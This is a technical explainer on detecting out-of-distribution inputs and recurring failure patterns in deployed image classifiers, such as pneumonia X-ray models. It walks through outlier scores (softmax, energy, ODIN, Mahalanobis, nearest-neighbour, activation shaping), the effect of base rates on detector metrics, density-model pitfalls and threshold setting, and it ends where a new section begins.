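# Detecting outliers and failure patterns in deployed machine-learning models

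## What counts as an outlier, a failure and a failure pattern

A training program produces a machine-learning model by fitting the parameters of a mathematical function to a set of examples. Once an organisation deploys the model on live data, nobody selects its inputs any more, and some will be unlike anything in the examples. The model will also repeat certain mistakes on the same kind of input, which may have been common in the examples. Neither problem necessarily causes an error message. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes such silent failures, in which the system stays available and returns valid-looking outputs while its predictions get worse.

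An outlier is an input from a different distribution than the training examples, and a failure is a wrong answer from the model. Researchers often use outlier detection as a substitute for detecting failures, but Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this can give a false sense of safety.

### How a classifier turns an image into an answer

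Suppose a hospital uses its own chest X-rays to train a model that sorts them into clear lungs, pneumonia and collapsed lung, and a second hospital then installs it. Such a model is called a classifier because it assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a similar case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained and tested pneumonia classifiers on 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana.

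The training images are a sample of all the X-rays that the first hospital's patients, scanners and routines could have produced, some more likely than others. That pool of possible images, with its probabilities, is the training distribution. A new image from the same pool is in-distribution, and one from a different pool is out-of-distribution (OOD). Much of the literature on neural networks uses "OOD" and "outlier" as synonyms. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish them in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, because a statistician's outlier can be a rare draw from the training distribution itself.

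Inside the classifier, a series of layers converts the pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers by which the network represents the image. The last layer takes weighted sums of those numbers and produces one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities, raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(class k) = exp(logit k) / sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j

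Logits of 2, 0 and −1 become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The probabilities always add up to 100% across the listed classes, even if the image is an X-ray of a knee. A high probability for pneumonia therefore means only that the model scored pneumonia higher than the other two classes.

The embedding may not separate outliers from the listed classes, because training rewards only features that help to separate those classes from each other. Li and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it photographs of dogs. The embeddings of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, because training had not required the network to distinguish them.

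### Four ways in which the data can change

Here x is an input and y is its correct answer. The second hospital may differ from the first in how often different images occur, P(x), how often different diagnoses occur, P(y), or the rule that connects images to diagnoses.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the image, stays the same. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group as typical causes. These can vary even within one hospital. Zech and colleagues found that Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than the inpatient wards, and that its images were archived with inverted colours, so air appeared white. Inverting the colours changes how pneumonia looks but not whether the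 patient has it, yet a model may still get the answer wrong. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) report in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* that COVID-19 classifiers were accurate on X-rays from sources they had trained on but poor on X-rays from other sources, because a network can learn to rely on differences between machines or in how patients were positioned.

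**Semantic shift** is the arrival of classes that the classifier was not trained on. If the second hospital treats tuberculosis, the classifier has no correct label for those patients. An X-ray of a tuberculous lung is a near outlier because it closely resembles the training classes, while the knee image is a far outlier. New classes and changed images can occur independently of each other. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates this with an example from driving, where a system may encounter an unknown object, such as a bicycle, or familiar objects at night.

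Most work on outlier detection aims at new classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to users, who normally want a model to handle covariate shift, where the inputs change but the classes don't, and to make no prediction on a new class. It allows an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where the operator may prefer a model that declines to predict on any unfamiliar input. Detectors do not separate new classes from covariate shift very well. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods easily mistake known classes in changed images for outliers, so a detector could flag scans of healthy lungs because they came from a new scanner.

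**Label shift**, which medical authors often call prevalence shift, is a change in how common each class is. P(y) changes, while P(x|y), how each disease looks, stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Each X-ray may then look ordinary even though the right conclusion from it has changed. For example, a shadow might be ten times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. If 1.2% of patients have pneumonia, the share Zech and colleagues give for the NIH data, a patient with the shadow has about an 11% chance of having pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, where the share is 34.2%, the chance is about 84%.

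**Concept drift** is a change in P(y|x), the correct labels for given images, and it can happen even if the images stay the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain patchy opacities that doctors would have labelled as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 but might label as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. A different labelling rule at a new site has the same effect. The text-processing program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser rule than the other two sites used. The gap between 34.2% and 1.2% therefore probably reflects both label shift (sicker patients, many of them too unstable to leave the ward) and a difference in what counts as pneumonia.

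The vocabulary is not settled. Yang and colleagues use "semantic (label) shift" for new classes, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for a changed relation between input and answer, also called concept drift. "Drift" usually implies a change over time, but some medical authors also use the term "setting drift" when a model moves to a new site.

The type matters when choosing a correction. A hospital can often correct for label shift by recalibrating the model's outputs, but Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that the same correction may badly harm the model if the real cause is a new scanner. The types also differ in how they can be detected. A single image can reveal a new class or a new scanner, but label shift is visible only across a batch. Pure concept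 drift doesn't change the inputs, so it can't be detected without new correct answers to compare with the model's outputs.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Whether an input is unusual and whether the model gets it wrong are two yes-or-no questions, which gives four cases.

| | The model's answer is right | The model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual input** | A plain case of pneumonia from the first hospital's scanner; output "pneumonia" | A faint case of pneumonia from the same scanner; output "clear lungs" |
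| **Unusual input** | A healthy lung from the second hospital, in inverted colours; output "clear lungs" | A case of tuberculosis, which is not on the list; output "pneumonia" |

For new classes the lower left cell is empty, because no listed answer can be right. For covariate shift it can be well filled. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise where an X-ray came from, and it identified about 96% of the Indiana images, so these were visibly different from the rest. Yet the pneumonia model trained on NIH data did not perform measurably worse in Indiana than at home. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a real loss.)

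The upper right cell is the dangerous one for anyone who relies on outlier detection. Guérin and colleagues knew where each test image came from, so they could simulate a perfect outlier detector and count how many of a classifier's errors it caught. In the 18 experiments with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. The errors it missed were on ordinary images. It missed a larger share of errors in the experiments with changed or deliberately manipulated images.

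Methods differ in which cells they can separate:

- An outlier score, a number computed for one input, is meant to separate the lower row from the upper. Even a perfect one flags correct and incorrect answers in the lower row alike.
- Failure prediction, which estimates for one input whether the answer is wrong, is meant to separate the right column from the left.
- Drift tests compare batches. They can show that the mix of inputs or outputs has changed, and they leave open which answers are wrong.
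- Estimates of accuracy without labels try to give the size of the right column as a whole.
- Slice discovery, a search for groups of inputs with many errors, works on the right column, but usually only on examples for which somebody has already supplied the correct answer.

In practice the first two overlap. Li and colleagues argue that scores based on embeddings measure whether the network's representation is atypical, and that scores based on logits measure whether the network is unsure which label to assign. Neither measures where the input came from. An ambiguous but otherwise ordinary X-ray can get a high outlier score from its logits. *CORE* (2026) describes the opposite blind spot, where all logit-based scores miss outliers that have confident logits.

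The line between the two rows is also less firm than the table suggests. Guérin and colleagues brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The step at which the photographs became outliers is a matter of choice, whereas sorting a prediction into one of the columns requires only the correct label.

### Slices and failure patterns

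One wrong answer may be due to chance, but a developer can repair a group of wrong answers that have something in common. A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property, such as X-rays from portable scanners or from patients over 80. A failure pattern is a slice, or more loosely a kind of situation, in which the model fails markedly more often than elsewhere. The looser definition matters for language models, where the shared property may be how a conversation develops.

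Collapsed lungs are a good example. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues note that these tubes often appear in the NIH images labeled with it. A network may therefore learn to detect the tube, which is easy to see, instead of the collapse, which is subtle. If a test set has 800 collapsed lungs with a tube and 200 without, a model that finds 95% of the first group and 40% of the second finds 84% overall, which may look acceptable. But in an emergency department, where patients arrive untreated, the same model would miss most cases. The X-rays it misses need not be outliers, since the training data also included untreated collapsed lungs.

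"Markedly more often" has to mean more often than chance would produce. A model with a 10% error rate will get three or more examples wrong in about 7% of random groups of ten, so anyone who inspects a hundred groups of that size should expect several false patterns.

### Measuring a detector, and why rare outliers spoil the result

To use an outlier score, an operator picks a threshold and flags every input that scores beyond it. Researchers usually evaluate the score with two metrics.

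AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more outlying score than a randomly chosen normal input. Suppose four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and two outliers score 4 and 6. The outlier scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. On the dogs described above, a score based on distance between embeddings reached 0.537.

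FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. The name is short for false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and it confuses many readers because the "positives" are the normal inputs. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of normal inputs flagged as outliers, is always 5% at this threshold.

AUROC depends heavily on which cases are compared, so easy outliers can inflate a detector's score. Zech and colleagues found a similar effect with a pneumonia classifier. Their model, trained on data from both NIH and Mount Sinai, reached 0.931 on the pooled data but only 0.733 within NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai. Ranking the pooled patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, scored 0.861.

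Neither figure reflects how common outliers are. If 1% of 100,000 inputs are outliers, a detector with an FPR95 of 20% catches 800 of the 1,000 outliers. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 normal inputs, or 4,950. Of its 5,750 flags, 800 are correct, or about 14%.

| Share of outliers | Outliers caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
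| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

Every row uses the same detector, with the same AUROC and FPR95. The top row resembles a benchmark with equal numbers of outliers and normal inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) calls that ratio inflated compared with real use. In the bottom row, a reviewer would open more than 60 flagged X-rays to find one outlier. For half of the flags in that row to be correct while the detector still caught 80 outliers, the threshold would have to accept 99.92% of normal inputs, but a threshold that strict would normally miss more outliers.

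The same thing happens with real data. Zech and colleagues set the threshold of the NIH-trained model to catch 95% of pneumonia cases at each hospital. The model wrongly flagged similar shares of patients without pneumonia, 75% at the NIH and 79% at Mount Sinai. But 1.5% of its flags were correct at the NIH, where pneumonia was rare, compared with 40.1% at Mount Sinai.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve for such cases. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The area under the curve helps only if outliers are about as common in the test set as they will be in deployment, and before deployment that frequency is often a guess.

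The base rate of outliers also limits the share of failures that an outlier detector can catch. Suppose the classifier gets every outlier wrong and one normal input in ten. With 1% outliers, 100,000 inputs produce 1,000 errors on outliers and 9,900 on normal inputs, so a perfect outlier detector would catch about 9% of all errors. The detector in the example would catch 800 of the 10,900 errors, plus any among its 4,950 false alarms.

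## Scoring one input as an outlier

Most outlier scores are single numbers computed from a classifier's embedding, its logits or both. They leave the classifier unchanged, so an operator can add them to a model already in use. Other methods retrain the classifier with example outliers, or train a separate model to estimate how probable each input is. Papers differ on whether outliers should score high or low, so a reader may need to check the direction of each score.

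### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the probability that softmax gives to the top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a test for outliers and for wrong answers alike:

MSP(x) = max over k of p(class k)

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) suggests that an input is an outlier. MSP is a poor guide to how likely a prediction is to be correct. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average MSP was 91%. But an outlier score only has to rank inputs, and real digits usually scored higher than the noise (AUROC 0.90). Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described MSP as a baseline that is not trivial to beat.

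Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose one X-ray gets the logits (5, 1, 0) and another gets (2, −2, −3). Each logit in the second set is 3 lower, so both X-rays get a top probability of about 0.976. MSP gives them the same score, even though the first X-ray's much larger logits are more typical of images like those in training.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits:

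E(x) = −T × log( sum of exp(logit k / T) over all classes k )

T is a constant called the temperature. With T = 1, the energy is minus the log-sum-exp of the logits. The log-sum-exp is about 5.02 for the first X-ray and 2.02 for the second, so their energies are about −5.02 and −2.02. Higher energy suggests an outlier, and a threshold between them would flag only the second X-ray.

Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. For the two X-rays, this gives −5.02 + 5 and −2.02 + 2, both equal to −0.02. Adding the largest logit cancels the difference between their energies. In a real case from the same paper, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, gave a top probability of 1.0 to a photograph from the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

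There is also a theoretical argument for energy. If one treats the logits as defining a probability distribution over inputs, then −log p(x) equals the energy plus a constant. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that the constant is the same for every input, so higher energy would mean lower probability.

But ordinary training does not make the logits define such a distribution. The usual training loss is −log of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class, and adding the same amount to all of an image's logits does not change it. Two networks could therefore have identical losses and very different energies. Liu and colleagues reply that each training step raises the correct logit and lowers the others, which on the whole lowers the energy of training images. Normal inputs therefore tend to have low energy, but nothing in ordinary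 training raises the energy of outliers.

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced before the energy score, keeps softmax but changes what goes into it. The detector first divides the logits by a temperature T. It then computes how each pixel affects the top probability, moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises that probability, and runs the altered image through the network again:

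x′ = x + ε × sign( gradient of log p(top class; T) with respect to x )

The score is the top probability for x′, and a low score suggests an outlier. Liang and colleagues found that the nudge tends to raise the score more for normal images than for outliers.

A high temperature can change the ranking of inputs. At T = 1, the top probability depends mostly on the gap between the two highest logits, so logits of (5, 3, −10) score 0.88, below the 0.976 of (5, 1, 0). At T = 1000, a value that Liang and colleagues used, the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the top logit and the average of all logits. That gap is 5.7 for the first set and 3 for the second, so the order reverses. No temperature can separate (5, 1, 0) from (2, −2, −3), because the differences between logits are the same in both sets, so only the nudge to the pixels could separate them.

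### Scores from the embedding

The last layer turns an embedding of hundreds or thousands of numbers into a few logits, and much of the information is lost. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measured how far an embedding lies from those of the training classes. They computed the mean embedding μ of each class, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which records how widely embeddings spread around their class mean in each direction. For an input with embedding h, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

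M(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

A large distance suggests an outlier. The paper uses the negative distance as its score, so normal inputs score high. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which normal embeddings vary a lot. Suppose the variance is 9 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. For an embedding 3 units from the mean, this distance is 1 if the embedding lies in the first direction and 9 if it lies in the second.

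The formula suits embeddings that form a Gaussian cloud around each class mean. Lee and colleagues argue that embeddings might have this shape, since Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But softmax probabilities don't imply Gaussian classes, because other distributions can produce the same form. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) ran a statistical test on the embeddings of each class and rejected the Gaussian assumption.

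*Igeood* (2022) notes that the covariance matrix often has no inverse, because training embeddings do not vary at all in some directions. With the usual substitute, a pseudo-inverse, those directions contribute nothing to the distance, so an outlier that differs from the training data only along them looks normal.

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption and compared each new embedding directly with stored ones. Their method first rescales every embedding to length 1, giving z = h / ‖h‖. It computes the distance from the new z to each stored training embedding, sorts the distances, and takes the k-th smallest as the score:

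r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

A large value means few training images lie nearby. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With k above 1, a single odd training image can't make an outlier look normal.

The rescaling lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 61 percentage points. Without it, the distances between normal images can be large, because normal images tend to have longer embeddings than outliers, and two long vectors can lie far apart even if they point in similar directions.

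Sun and colleagues also prove that their rule matches the best possible detector, but only if outliers are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense region of normal embeddings. Near outliers violate that condition. In Li and colleagues' experiment, for example, the embeddings of dogs fell among those of cats.

### Mixed scores and edited activations

Since logits and embeddings miss different outliers, several methods use both. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, starts from the directions in which training embeddings vary most. It removes the part of a new embedding that lies along them and measures the length of the remainder, called the residual. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the score as

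ViM(x) = log-sum-exp of the logits − α × ‖residual‖

where the constant α brings the residual to the scale of the logits. A low value suggests an outlier. If an X-ray of a knee happened to get the logits (5, 1, 0), its energy would look normal. With a residual of length 4 and α = 0.5, its ViM score would fall from 5.02 to 3.02.

Other methods edit the individual numbers in the embedding, called activations, before the last layer turns them into logits. The detector then computes an ordinary score, usually energy, from the new logits. Outliers often produce a few abnormally large activations, so ReAct caps every activation at a fixed value b, a high percentile of the activations on training data. With b = 2, the activations (0.2, 0.5, 1, 8) become (0.2, 0.5, 1, 2), and any class whose logit was high because of the 8 gets a much lower logit.

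ASH (activation shaping) sets all activations below a chosen percentile of the same input to zero. One version leaves the remaining activations as they are, a second replaces them with their average, and a third, ASH-S, multiplies them by exp(r), where

r = sum of all activations / sum of the activations above the percentile

SCALE, a later variant, multiplies every activation by exp(r) and removes none. With the percentile at 50, the factor is about 2.9 for the activations (0.2, 0.5, 1, 8) and 6.7 for the flatter set (2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6). SCALE therefore amplifies the logits more when the activations are flatter, which helps if normal inputs have flatter activations than outliers.

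Guglielmo and Masana checked this condition on four standard combinations of dataset and network, and it failed in three. They also found a more serious problem in newer networks. Older designs set negative activations to zero, so r is always at least 1, but many newer designs, including eight of the ten high-scoring ImageNet models they list, allow negative activations. For the activations (−3, −2, 1, 3), r is −0.25 and the factor is 0.78, so the step that should amplify the activations shrinks them. ASH-S reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on an older ImageNet network but 0.23 on a vision transformer, which is much worse than guessing.

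Their own method, ranked activation shift, has no percentile or cap to choose. It first sorts the activations of each normal image by size and averages the sorted lists to get a profile of the typical largest activation, the typical second largest and so on. For a new input, it replaces the largest activation with the first number in the profile, the second largest with the second, and so on. With a profile of (3, 1.5, 0.5, 0.1), the activations (0.2, 8, 1, 0.5) become (0.1, 3, 1.5, 0.5). Every input ends up with the same set of values, so its energy depends only on which activations are large and how well they match the weights of a class.

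This makes ranked activation shift more stable across networks, though not always the best. On the older ImageNet network, its AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for SCALE. On the vision transformer, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.69 for SCALE.

### Combining scores and layers

By 2025 there were dozens of scores, and the best one depended on the network and the outliers. Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combined several of them into one. The ensemble includes SCALE, ViM and a score based on the distance to the nearest class mean. It also doubles the result if the nearest class mean and the largest logit indicate the same class. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer, these classes matched for 90% of normal images but only 43% to 66% of outliers, depending on the dataset.

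Rakotoarivony also proves that a product of scores separates normal inputs from outliers at least as well as the best single score in it, assuming that the scores vary together more strongly on normal inputs than on outliers. The proof measures separation as the difference between the two groups' average scores. This measure is weak because doubling a score doubles the difference without changing the ranking of inputs or, therefore, the AUROC. The experimental results are better evidence for the ensemble. With one ImageNet network, it lowered the average FPR95 to 27.6%, about 6 points below the best existing method.

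All the scores so far use information from the end of the network. Early layers respond to simpler properties, such as texture and contrast, which the last layers may discard, so images from an unfamiliar scanner could be easier to detect in the early layers. Lee and colleagues had already computed Mahalanobis distances at several layers and added them up using learned weights, but learning the weights requires example outliers.

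Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, avoid the weights by merging the layers first. Their method, PRISM, works as follows:

1. It averages the output of each selected layer over the image, which leaves one vector per layer, and rescales each vector to length 1.
2. It joins the vectors into one long embedding.
3. It finds the 512 directions in which this embedding varies most on training data.
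4. It computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class within those directions, and the squared length of the residual outside them.
5. It multiplies the two numbers. A large product suggests an outlier.

In the product, a small value of one factor can hide a large value of the other. On a group of medical benchmarks, the residual alone had an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.949 for the product. On ordinary photographs, the residual alone had an AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.899 for the product. An operator who doesn't know which kind of outlier to expect would probably still prefer the product.

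### What each score stores and costs

| Score | What the operator stores | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, energy | Nothing | Almost none |
| ODIN | T and ε | A gradient computation and a second run of the network |
| Mahalanobis | One mean per class, one covariance matrix | One distance per class |
| Nearest neighbour | Embeddings of the training set, or of a sample | A search through them |
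| ViM | The main directions of the training embeddings, and α | A projection |
| ReAct | The cap b | One comparison per activation |
| ASH, SCALE | The percentile | Finding the cut-off, then rescaling or removing activations |
| Ranked activation shift | One reference profile | One sort |
| PRISM | 512 directions, class means, one covariance matrix | A projection and one distance per class |

Storage matters mainly for the nearest-neighbour score. For an ImageNet network whose embedding has 2,048 numbers, the Mahalanobis score requires storing about 6 million numbers, which takes 25 megabytes. The nearest-neighbour score requires storing the embeddings of all the roughly 1.3 million training images, which takes about 10 gigabytes. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the embeddings worked about as well, which reduces the storage to 0.1 gigabytes.

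They also timed the scores on that network. MSP and energy took 7.04 milliseconds per image, nearly all of it spent running the classifier. The nearest-neighbour score took 10.31 milliseconds with all the embeddings and 7.04 with 1% of them, while the Mahalanobis score took 35.83. They report 7.05 milliseconds for ODIN, which looks too low for a method that runs the network twice, so the figure probably leaves out the gradient step. The Mahalanobis score may be slow partly because of how it was implemented, since Krumpl and colleagues report that PRISM, which also computes Mahalanobis distances, adds less than 1% to the running time if the network processes at least 16 images at once.

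### Training with example outliers

Ordinary training never shows the network an input for which "none of these" is the right response. Outlier exposure adds such inputs. The developer collects a large set of images from outside the listed classes and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all K classes whenever it sees one:

loss = −log p(correct class | normal image) + λ × average over k of −log p(class k | outlier)

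The constant λ sets the weight of the second term, which is lowest when every class gets a probability of 1/K. With three classes, that minimum is log 3, or about 1.10. For an outlier with the logits (5, 1, 0), the term is 3.02, so training pushes those logits closer together. After training, the operator can use MSP with no extra computation per input.

The logits (2, −2, −3) also give 3.02, because this loss, like softmax, depends only on differences. Liu and colleagues changed the second term so that it acts on energy directly. Their version penalises normal images whose energy is above a limit m_in, and outliers whose energy is below a limit m_out:

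penalty = average of max(0, E(normal) − m_in)² + average of max(0, m_out − E(outlier))²

If m_in is −20 and m_out is −5, a normal image with an energy of −12 adds 8² = 64 to the penalty, and an outlier with the same energy adds 7² = 49. Training with this penalty therefore pushes the energies of normal images and outliers apart, which ordinary training does not ensure. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 33.0% for energy without this training, 8.5% for outlier exposure and 3.3% for energy with this training. The best values of m_in and m_out depend on the network, so *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, based them on its own classifier's energies for normal and outlier validation images.

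Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) describe two limits of this approach in *BootOOD*. First, the gains depend on how well the collected outliers represent those that will turn up later. If a hospital trained its classifier with photographs of furniture and animals as outliers, that might help it recognise an image of a knee as an outlier, but it would help less with a near outlier such as tuberculosis. Second, a network that has to accommodate a wide variety of outliers may get worse at its main task.

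BootOOD makes artificial outliers from the normal data by mixing the embeddings of two images from different classes, for example 60% of one and 40% of the other. The mixture falls between the classes, where near outliers often lie. During training, an additional part of the network pushes these mixtures towards shorter embeddings than real images have. After training, the detector uses standard scores such as MSP or embedding length. The developer doesn't have to collect outliers, but a mixture of two known classes can only represent outliers that lie between them, and a new disease with a feature of its own may lie elsewhere.

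### Density models and the likelihood paradox

An operator can also detect outliers without a classifier. A density model is a generative model that learns the distribution of training images and assigns each image x a likelihood p(x). An image with a low likelihood should be an outlier, since the training distribution rarely produces anything like it. This criterion is close to the textbook definition of an outlier, and the method needs no class labels. However, the operator must train, store and run a second model, which may be larger than the classifier.

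In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues reported that flagging inputs with low likelihoods can fail badly. Their density models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A detector based on these models would have accepted the house numbers and flagged the normal photographs first. A likely cause is that house numbers are smooth, simple images whose pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours, so almost any image model gives them a high likelihood. Liu and colleagues cite such failures as their reason for deriving a score from a classifier.

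One explanation, based on typical sets, is that the most likely single outcome may hardly ever occur. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, yet nearly every run has between 550 and 650 heads, because there are vastly more such sequences. The sequences that make up nearly all the probability form the typical set, and all-heads lies outside it. The same thing can happen with images, because each has thousands of pixel values. The remedy is to flag an image if its likelihood is far above or below the average for normal images.

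This test accepts any outlier that happens to have an average likelihood. That can easily occur with a single image, but the test is more likely to detect a large batch of outliers. The typical-set explanation is also open to doubt. A run of 1,000 heads is a possible result of tossing that coin, whereas pictures of house numbers are not among the photographs that CIFAR-10 samples, so their true likelihood under that distribution should be close to zero. A model that gives them a high likelihood has estimated the distribution wrongly, and typical sets don't explain why.

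The other common repair is to compare two models:

score(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

Here p is the density model of the normal data, and q is a model of images in general or of a background that normal images and outliers share. If house numbers get a high likelihood under p only because they are simple, they also get one under q, and the effect cancels in the ratio. With invented figures, a normal photograph might have a log-likelihood of −5,000 under p and −5,200 under q, which gives a score of 200. A house number might have −4,500 under p and −4,400 under q, which gives a score of −100. The house number has the higher likelihood under p, but its lower score correctly ranks it as the outlier.

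Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio is a principled method, not just a fix for a flaw. There is a good mathematical case for that view. If both distributions were known, the ratio would be the best possible test of whether x came from p or from q. The ratio also doesn't depend on how the image is encoded. Measuring brightness on a logarithmic scale, for instance, would change p(x) and could change how images rank by it, but the ratio would stay the same because the change affects both models equally.

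Choosing q is difficult because any choice is an assumption about outliers. Using p(x) alone assumes that outliers are spread evenly over all possible pixel values, which is unrealistic. If q is a general image model, it may give a tuberculous lung and a healthy one almost the same likelihood, so the score would still depend on how precisely p had learned the healthy lung. A q that closely fits one kind of outlier may barely help detect another.

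### Setting the threshold

An operator can set the threshold for any of these scores without seeing an outlier. The operator scores a set of normal inputs not used in training, chooses what share of them to accept, usually 95%, and sets the threshold to accept that share. With 1,000 held-out X-rays and energy as the score, the threshold is the 950th lowest energy.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives the same rule for nearest-neighbour distances. It sorts the n distances in a reference dataset in ascending order and uses the one at position n × (1 − α) as the threshold, where α is the false alarm rate the operator will tolerate. The reference data shouldn't be the classifier's training images. Training has fitted the network to them, so their embeddings usually lie closer together than those of new normal images, and a threshold based on them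 would flag more than the intended 5% of normal images.

The size of the held-out set also matters. With 1,000 images, chance alone can make the real false alarm rate anything from about 3.6% to 6.4%. Rare outliers require a very strict threshold, such as one that accepts 99.92% of normal inputs. Fewer than one of the 1,000 images would fall beyond that threshold, and an operator would need 12,500 normal images for ten to fall beyond it.

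Most scores also have other settings, which researchers have often chosen using outliers. Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε for ODIN. For each outlier dataset, they picked the combination with the lowest FPR95 on 1,000 of its images and tested on the rest. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives a separate ε for every outlier dataset. A hospital has to choose one ε before it knows which outliers will arrive. *Generalized ODIN* replaces the search with one that needs only normal data.

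Lee and colleagues measured how much this kind of tuning helps by tuning each detector once on images from the outlier dataset used in the test and once on adversarial images, which are normal images with small changes designed to fool the classifier. In the worst case, a classifier trained on the 100-class version of CIFAR was given pictures of house numbers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images.

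| Score | Outliers caught, tuned on the same kind of outlier | Outliers caught, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| ODIN | 62.7% | 12.2% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.9% | 41.9% |

MSP has nothing to tune, so its result stays the same, while ODIN drops below it. For several other pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis score lost less than one point. Liang and colleagues had reported that the choice of outliers for tuning ODIN didn't seem to matter, but adversarial images may be a worse substitute than a different set of real outliers.

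Krumpl and colleagues tested that too, by learning the layer weights of the Mahalanobis ensemble from one outlier dataset at a time. The best weights were largest for early layers on one medical task, middle layers on another and late layers on ImageNet. Even two sets of near outliers for the same ImageNet classifier led to different weights. In their main comparison, the ensemble had an average AUROC of 0.98 on three medical tasks, the highest of any method, but 0.54 on ImageNet.

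The medical result shows that tuning can help an operator who has a representative sample of future outliers. For an operator without one, results from a detector tuned on the same kind of outlier it is tested on are too optimistic. PRISM uses the same settings everywhere and computes all its stored statistics from normal data. Its designers did compare different numbers of directions on the outlier benchmarks, but the average FPR95 only varied between 23.7% and 25.8%, so this choice can't account for much of its performance.

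## How well outlier scores separate unusual inputs

On standard benchmarks, outlier scores separate normal inputs from far outliers fairly well, and from near outliers less well. But a score that works well on one benchmark can be worse than guessing on another, and retraining the same network with a different recipe can change which score works best.

### Building a benchmark

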